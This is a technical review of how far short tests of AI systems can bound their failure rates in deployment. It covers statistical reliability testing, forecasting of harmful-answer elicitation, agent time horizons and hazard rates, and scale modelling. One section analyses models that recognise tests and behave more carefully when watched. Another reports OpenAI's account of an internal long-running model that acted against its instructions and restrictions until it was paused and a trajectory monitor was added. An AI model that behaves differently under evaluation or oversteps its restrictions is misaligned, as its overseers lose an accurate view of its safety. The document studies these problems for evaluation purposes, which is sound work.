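Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10^(−9) in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To show by the rule of three that the failure probability is that low, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure.

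They also considered extrapolating from bugs that testers had already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each fix cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value, and that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But even if the line were exactly right, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The trend predicts how reliable the program will be after the bugs are fixed, but it doesn't shorten the testing needed to find them.

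Another possible shortcut is to run several separately written programs and take the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about once in 10^10 hours. If they share weaknesses and fail together once in 10^7 hours, a 100-year test still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, so several versions tend to fail on them at once. A developer who uses one language model to check another should also expect some joint failures, especially if both were trained on similar text.

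Despite such results, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding systems it covers, but notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

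It has also become much easier to accumulate test hours. A million copies of a system would accumulate 10^10 hours in just over a year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit, and point out that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results matter more as tests get longer. If a checker catches a fraction d of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(dn). Missing half of the failures at random only doubles the bound. But if the checker never recognises one kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and no number of clean trials can bound its rate.

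### What kinds of earlier evidence help?

Because the prior matters so much, developers need good reasons for theirs. One possible reason is the past success of their development method. If the method has produced n reliable products out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next product will be reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, far below the confidence that a safety-critical system needs. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

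Engineers often have only a partial belief about a system's failure rate, such as 80% confidence that it is below some value. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

Suppose a developer needs 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and is already 80% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 80% of the weight at exactly 1 in 10,000 and 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the claim are 4 × e^(0.0009n). They reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, at about 1,730 trials, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If the developer were instead 80% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the worst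 prior would put 80% of the weight just below that value and 20% just above it. Clean trials can't distinguish two rates so close together, so confidence would stay at 80% however long the test.

A system might also have no faults of the relevant kind. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is mainly evidence for this "probability of perfection". Suppose it is 1% before testing, with the other 99% spread evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability of perfection rises to 91%, because the trials are strong evidence against frequent failures. If the only alternative is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it rises to 1.01%, because a system that fails that rarely would pass all 1,000 trials about 99% of the time.

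*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for deploying self-driving cars in stages, where safe operation to date determines how far the next stage may go. By the even-odds formula, if each stage adds 10% to the total clean use, its chance of a failure is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Over many stages, the chances of success multiply to the same total as in a single large release, because the intermediate terms cancel, so staging doesn't make a failure less likely overall. However, an early failure harms fewer people and can stop the expansion.

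After a failure, the developer may fix the problem and start a new record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites Littlewood and Wright's result that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one failure on the record, the flat prior gives (t₀/(t₀ + t))² as the chance of t clean hours, so a chance of one in two falls to one in four. Retraining a model to remove a failure can introduce a new one, in which case even this calculation overestimates the chance of clean operation.

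### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer. One query might do so once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 10 million, but both will usually pass a single trial. Jones and colleagues call this probability the query's elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

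They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, says that under broad conditions the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. The share S of queries that exceed a high score then falls exponentially with the score, so that

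ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score, S = 1/n, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The formula printed in the paper has −b in place of +b, which does not follow from the previous line.) Converting scores back to probabilities gives

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−β),

with β = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). This is a power law, so a forecaster can fit a straight line to the test results on logarithmic axes and extend it. Suppose the values for 100 and 1,000 queries are 10 and 7. Each further factor of ten then multiplies −ln p by 0.7.

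| Number of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 10 million | 1.7 | 19% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic language models, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling many outputs. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small set of queries and checked the forecast against a larger set. For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

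| What they forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% did. The straight-line method underestimated, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

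If 72% of the forecasts were off by a factor of ten or less and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the remaining forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These large relative errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. They would matter more in a deployment large enough for tiny probabilities to add up. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

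In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for useful harmful information. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some query in the larger set did. The forecast was above 50% in 75% of these cases.

They also tested whether different system prompts (instructions that set a model's role) could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-protecting actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to how a model acts during real work.

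None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. The line is also fitted over a narrow range. In a test of 900 queries, the ten highest scores run from roughly the top 1 in 90 to the top 1 in 900, a tenfold range, and a forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line by another factor of 100.

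As n grows, −ln p approaches zero, so the formula's forecast probability approaches 100% for any model. If a model's safeguards kept every query's failure probability below 1%, the formula would eventually overestimate the danger. It can also underestimate the danger, for example if one query in a million contains an unusual phrase that always triggers a failure and all other queries are harmless. The ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary queries would not reveal that risk. The method works best when danger rises gradually from one query to the next.

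### When real inputs differ from test inputs

Every calculation so far assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose that some kinds of input are up to w times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use can then be up to w times the rate in the test, so the rule of three gives

p ≈ 3w/n.

If some kinds of input are up to ten times as common in deployment as in the test (w = 10), the developer needs ten times as many clean trials for the same bound. If a share ε of real inputs is of a kind that never appeared in the test, w is infinite for that kind, and the test cannot exclude a failure rate of ε. Three million clean trials therefore support a bound near one in a million only if untested kinds make up much less than one in a million real inputs.

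Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Jones and colleagues left this problem out of their experiments. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and users may find new uses for it.

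### A model that recognises the test

A difference between test and real inputs can matter even if it has nothing to do with the task. Some language models have produced written reasoning that identifies a situation as a likely test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its clean record overstates how safe it is.

Let r be the share of test inputs that a model recognises as tests, and s the share of real inputs that it mistakes for tests. Suppose it fails with probability f on inputs that it treats as real and never on inputs that it treats as tests. Its failure rate is (1 − r)f in the test and (1 − s)f in use. After n clean trials, the bound on the failure rate in use is therefore

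(3/n) × (1 − s)/(1 − r).

| Share of tests recognised (r) | Bound after 3 million clean trials, if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1.8 in a million |
| 90% | 9 in a million |
| 99% | 90 in a million |
| 100% | none |

Here r should be the recognition rate on the tests that could have exposed the failure. A model might recognise half of all tests but 99% of those that give it a chance to do something dangerous, perhaps because such chances look contrived. Using the average rate of 50% would then give a bound 50 times too low.

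Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives an incomplete measure of r, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them. A high r does no harm if the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. Recognising a test can even make a model behave worse, for example if it treats the test as fiction and takes risks that it would avoid with a real user. To measure the effect on behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same, and compare what the model does.

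Forecasts from elicitation probabilities have the same weakness. If the model recognises every test query, all the scores reflect how it behaves when tested. The scores may lie on a straight line, and the forecast may be accurate for millions more test queries but far too low for real ones.

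## Can short runs predict what a model does over hours or days?

Treating many short test runs as equivalent to one long run assumes a constant hazard rate. This assumption matters most for agents, language models that use tools and take many actions in a row to complete a task.

### A half-life for AI agents

If an agent fails at a constant rate h, its chance of getting through a task of length t is

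S(t) = e^(−ht).

This chance halves each time the task gets longer by ln(2)/h, the agent's half-life. Doubling the length squares the chance. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks should complete 81% of two-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 8% of 24-hour tasks.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that this formula roughly describes results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is the half-life, and the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of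 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Human results did not fit a constant hazard. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so with a constant hazard they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) They completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord points out that the data also mix people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person had a constant hazard.

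The t in the formula is human working time, not the agent's running time. An agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, so we can't read off from the horizon how long the agent can safely run. If it works ten times as fast as a person and runs for ten hours on one long project, it attempts 100 hours of human work, or 20 half-lives. With a constant hazard, its chance of getting everything right is about one in a million.

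### The gap in Claude Opus 4.5's results

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.322 × 289 minutes, or about 93 minutes.

The table compares the constant-hazard curve with two others that pass through both reported values. METR's curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where T is the 50% horizon and β sets the slope. The Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), is a standard way to let the hazard change with time.

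| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 3% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.58 | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 28% |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 22% |

The constant-hazard model is therefore too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones.

Some of the gap may be noise. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, puts the lower end of the 95% range for the model's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes, and its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Under a constant hazard, even the lower end implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the reported 27 minutes, though that figure is uncertain too.

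A mix of easier and harder tasks could also produce the gap. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent has a half-life of 21 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70%. Its overall success rate would then be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, matching the reported results. The hazard for the whole suite would fall about ninefold as tasks get longer, because the agent would by then have failed nearly all the harder tasks, even though the hazard on any single task stays constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

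METR's horizon estimates also depend on how it fits the curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that its curve leaves almost no room for failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, nearly doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

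Until March 2026, a mistake in the fit also made every curve slightly too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses for tasks nobody had timed fall within a factor of four.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

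The gap could also reflect a real change in the hazard. With a Weibull curve, the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At k = 0.6, the hazard at the end of a task is about 40% of the hazard at the end of a task one-tenth as long.

Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data in a blog post and found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its two horizons suggested a k closer to the human value, but Hamilton's fit gave it about the same k as other agents.

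Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve were each the better fit for seven of the 14 language models, so the data could not show which was better overall. The two curves nearly coincide around 50% success, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. Useful work often needs 99% reliability.

METR's horizon curve plots an AI agent's success rate against task length. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this curve cannot show that an agent's hazard falls during a task, however precisely METR measures it. The hazard is the agent's failure rate at each moment, given that it hasn't yet failed. It falls over time if its shape parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Under a standard model of varying task difficulty, a curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. Opus 4.5's curve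 has a β of 0.58, so its hazard on each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Let a task of difficulty Z have success probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs then both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k),

which is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. If the hazard is constant, two runs at one-hour tasks both succeed as often as one run at two-hour tasks. If it falls, with k = 0.5, they match one run at four-hour tasks. If it rises, with k = 2, they match one run at 1.4-hour tasks.

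In METR's data, the typical multiplier for the strongest models was about 1.3 on the original suite and 1.4 on the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses gave a 95% interval that indicated a falling hazard. But the evidence for a rise is fragile. On the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely on the rising side, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

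A multiplier below 2 could also mean that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one, even if the hazard stays constant during a run. METR scores each task as a whole and at only one length. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary the length of the same task.

### The ceiling of the task suite

METR also has few tasks at the lengths where developers now need predictions. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None takes more than 30 hours, so small groups of tasks have a large influence on the strongest models' results. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. In 2026, METR warned on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier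 AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks involve software and research. On tasks that require using a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes.

### What changes during a run

A run can become riskier as it continues. An early error stays in the agent's context (the text it takes as input), and later steps may build on it. The original instructions become a smaller and more distant part of that context. Files change, other people act, and a page the agent read an hour ago may be out of date. The agent can't undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The risk can also fall during a run, for example if the hardest part of a task is understanding it at the start.

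Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed most of these complications to see whether length alone makes models fail. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The task required no plan or outside knowledge: in every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

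If each step succeeds with a constant probability p, the number of steps at which half the runs are still error-free is

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of completing a run without an error falls to 50% after about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so small improvements per step greatly lengthen the run. All but the smallest models tested were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but this is well below the rate on the first step.

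Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost entirely avoided this loss. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, including in larger models. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

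Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models recalculated each turn without referring to their previous answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that don't reason.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tested got past six. A short test without written reasoning can therefore be a very poor guide to a long run with it. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on such an artificial task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Their measure also treats any error as final, whereas a real agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it.

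Different abilities can fail at different points in the same run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed models for hundreds of steps and scored three abilities separately: recognising a record seen before, processing the current record, and keeping a count. Recognition errors became more common as the run went on, while the count stayed perfect and processing was roughly stable. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every repetition of the experiment. When the rules were restated before each step, recognition errors appeared within 25 steps in every repetition, even though restating the rules might seem an obvious cure for fading instructions.

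### Tasks at several lengths

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. It looks as if agents become more likely to fail at each step as a run goes on, although the later steps might simply be harder.

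*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths.

| Task length | Average success, ten models |
|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% |
| Medium | 59.8% |
| Long | 50.5% |
| Very long | 52.1% |

One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. A constant hazard predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. The average across ten models was 76.3% on short tasks and stayed above the 34% that a constant hazard predicts for long ones. But averaging strong and weak models slows the decline, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

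Average success was slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones. Making a run of the same task longer can't make it more likely to succeed, whether the hazard rises or falls, so either the tasks differed in more than length or the difference is noise. Early failures also suggest that the tasks differed in difficulty. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks but in 25% of very long ones. Errors that lead to further errors, the explanation given in *Beyond pass@1*, can't fully account for this, because an agent still on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

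### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Even when a model fails equally often in short and long runs, its failures may be less predictable in the long ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question at least 30 times, with different random choices each time. They divided the error into squared bias and variance, as in the earlier comparison of ensembles, but here the variance is the scatter among one model's answers rather than among separately trained networks. The error of a model that always picks the same wrong option is therefore all bias. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

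The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behaviour. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, they also split the answers to each science question, and the attempts at each software repair, at the median length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

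The comparison doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model that is already confused may reason for longer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger models' errors were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, errors became more consistent with size on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to the target, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

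The researchers suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. But simple accumulation would make incoherence fall as runs get longer. Suppose each of T steps adds the same small push b in a wrong direction, plus independent noise with variance v. The squared bias is then b²T² and the variance is only vT, so bias makes up most of the error in long runs. However, variance also grows as T² if each run starts in a random wrong direction and keeps going that way. Self-conditioning or an early wrong guess that the agent never revisits could cause this.

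In that case, watching one run for longer doesn't help predict the next. The average error per step varies as much between long runs as between short ones, so it is not self-averaging in time.

Averaging answers over repeated runs reduces the scatter. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't average actions such as sending an email.

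Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They limit this conclusion to cases where training rewarded the right thing. If the training objective was wrong, they expect the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

### Why many short runs need not equal one long run

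A system is ergodic if one long run visits the same states, in the same proportions, as a large set of separate copies occupies at a single moment. Physicists can then replace an average over copies with an average over time. This requires the copies to be spread over the system's usual states already, but test runs of an agent typically all begin from a fresh start.

Short runs can show how often a system leaves its starting state while showing very little of what it does afterwards. The simple magnet described earlier, which switches between two opposite states, is an example. With 200 units, it takes about 22,000 steps on average to switch. A hundred runs of 1,000 steps, all starting at +1, will contain four or five switches in total, and so will one run of 100,000 steps, so the short runs measure the switching rate correctly. But they spend nearly all their time near +1, whereas the long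 run spends about half its time in each state.

An agent may never return to its starting state at all. Suppose it makes an error with probability 1% per step until its first error, and 20% per step from then on. The chance of an error at step i is

0.2 − 0.19 × 0.99^(i−1),

which is 1% at the first step, 2.6% at the tenth, 13% at the hundredth and 20% at the thousandth. A hundred runs of ten steps have an average error rate of 1.8%. One run of 1,000 steps contains the same number of steps, but its average error rate is 18%. Doing a million more short runs would only measure the 1.8% more precisely.

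Restarting this agent with a clean context every ten steps would bring the long run's error rate back down to 1.8%, if the task can be divided that way. But restarting doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions are often irreversible, so the state of a real task usually can't be reset between attempts.

### A model built for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which the company's existing evaluations, run before deployment, missed failures that appeared in long runs. The case involved an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes acted against its instructions or restrictions, and OpenAI paused access to it.

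OpenAI attributes the problem partly to persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when something blocked them, while this one often kept trying. Each new attempt is another chance for a long run to go wrong, even if no attempt is riskier than the last. The company also found that its models remembered instructions worse in long runs. Training the model to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer.

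Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and it says a useful evaluation should match the length of real runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. Passing tests of single actions doesn't rule out such failures, no matter how many actions are tested.

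OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This is a developer's account of its own model, and it doesn't give failure rates or run lengths. It shows that the earlier evaluations missed something important, but not how long a test would need to be to catch the problem.

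## How should a small experiment be designed to test the extrapolation?

OpenAI's earlier evaluations differed from real use in a way that mattered. Every small experiment differs from the real thing in some way, so its designer must choose which properties to match and how to correct for the others. Naval architects have long made this choice when testing ship models in water tanks.

### What a ship model can't match

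Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2022), in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics*, explain that a model with the right shape would also have to match two ratios:

- The Froude number, V/√(gL), compares inertia with gravity and governs the waves a ship makes.
- The Reynolds number, VL/ν, compares inertia with viscosity and governs friction and turbulence.

Here V is speed, L is length, g is the strength of gravity and ν is the viscosity of the water.

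Suppose a ship sails at 10 metres per second and a model of it is 1/25 as long. The model must move √25 = 5 times slower, at 2 metres per second, to match the ship's Froude number. It must move 25 times faster, at 250 metres per second, to match the ship's Reynolds number, so no single speed matches both.

Testers therefore match the waves and correct the friction by calculation. They split the resistance coefficient (resistance relative to speed squared and hull area) into friction and a remainder, and assume that only the friction part differs between model and ship. Course notes from Istanbul Technical University give the standard formula for the friction part, 0.075/(log₁₀Re − 2)², where Re is the Reynolds number. If the ship's Reynolds number is 1 billion, the model's is 8 million, or 125 times lower. The formula then gives 0.00153 for the ship and 0.00312 for the model. If the model's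 measured total is 0.0045, the remainder is 0.00138 and the predicted total for the ship is 0.00291. Without the correction, the prediction would be 55% too high.

The weak point is the assumption that the remainder stays the same. Viscosity also affects the waves, and Terziev and colleagues cite a calculation in which it contributed up to 10% of wave resistance. The two effects interact, so correcting each separately leaves an error. One alternative is to test a family of model sizes and extend the trend, but according to the course notes, this is expensive and a long extrapolation can contain large errors.

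### Which ratios can a small network match?

Bergsma and colleagues designed the Celerity language models so that their loss curves would match. These models show how many ratios a careful developer can hold constant. The table compares the smallest and largest models, both trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Quantity | 300 million parameters | 3.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 | 20 |
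| Width divided by depth | 49 | 51 |
| Base learning rate, before the rule for size | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total training tokens | 6 billion | 78 billion |
| Context length divided by width | 12.8 | 4 |
| Share of parameters in the vocabulary tables | over half | about 13% |

Only the first three of the six rows match. Tokens per parameter and total tokens conflict in the same way as the two ship ratios. A small network can train on as much text per parameter as the large one, or on the same total amount, but not both. If a fact appears once in every billion tokens, it appears about six times in the small Celerity model's training data and about 78 times in the large model's. Training the small model on all 78 billion tokens would make the counts equal, but it would also raise the small model's tokens per parameter to 260 and change the shape of its loss curve.

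A developer could match the last row by giving the small model a smaller vocabulary, but this would split the text into different tokens, so the loss per token would no longer measure the same thing.

Some mismatches have a known correction, as the ship's friction does. Marin, an open project that trains language models, built a family called Delphi in which larger models train for longer. According to the card for one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the learning rate is multiplied by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. Like the friction correction, this one covers a single known effect and leaves out any interaction that nobody has measured.

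### Finite-size scaling

Physicists often measure several sizes and look for a rule that connects them, instead of relying on one faithful small model. In finite-size scaling, they assume that size and time matter only in a certain combination. For networks of width n after t training steps, the assumption could be

gap(t, n) = F(t/n^z),

where the gap is the difference in loss between a network and one twice as wide, F is an unknown curve, and z is an exponent to be fitted. If the assumption holds, gaps measured at different widths fall on a single curve when we plot them against t/n^z. Some quantities also need a power of n on the vertical axis.

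In an invented example, the gap between a network and the next larger one passes a threshold that the experimenter fixed beforehand after 1,000 steps at width 256, 2,800 steps at width 512 and 8,000 steps at width 1,024. Each doubling of the width multiplies this departure time by about 2.8, which is 2^1.5, so the exponent z is about 1.5. Width 4,096 is four times 1,024, so its departure should come after about 8,000 × 4^1.5 = 64,000 steps.

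Three points can exclude some alternatives to a power law, but they can't establish one. The next table shows three rules fitted to only the first two departure times.

| How departure time grows with width | Prediction at width 1,024 | Prediction at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| As the logarithm of width | 4,600 | 8,200 |
| As a power of width | 7,800 | 61,000 |
| Exponentially | 22,000 | 5 billion |

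The third network departed at 8,000 steps, which fits only the power law. The departure time would grow logarithmically if gaps grew as fast as the Grönwall bound allows, and exponentially if there were barriers like the magnet's.

Testing the forecast of 64,000 steps requires training networks of width 4,096 and 8,192. If the measured departure times could be off by 10% either way, the forecast ranges from about 48,000 to 87,000. A departure at 20,000 steps or close agreement at 150,000 would refute the rule. The rule would also fail if the departure times fitted but the curves had different shapes when plotted against t/n^1.5.

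Even a correct rule may not help with the planned run. If the number of steps grows as n², going from width 256 to 4,096 makes training 256 times as long but the period of agreement only 64 times as long. The wider networks would then separate after a smaller fraction of their training.

*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applied this method to untrained networks by following two different inputs through the layers. Depth is treated as time, and the key combination is depth divided by width, so z is 1. The analysis does not extend to training.

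*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applied finite-size scaling to grokking, the delayed rise in accuracy on new examples. It combined 350 runs into one curve by multiplying training time by p^(1/ν), where p is the modulus of the arithmetic task. The best value of ν was 1.50 for average accuracy and 1.39 for the time at which accuracy reached half, both close to the 1.444 from a separate renormalisation calculation. But all 350 networks had 500 neurons, so the experiment tested scaling with the size of the task, not the size of the network.

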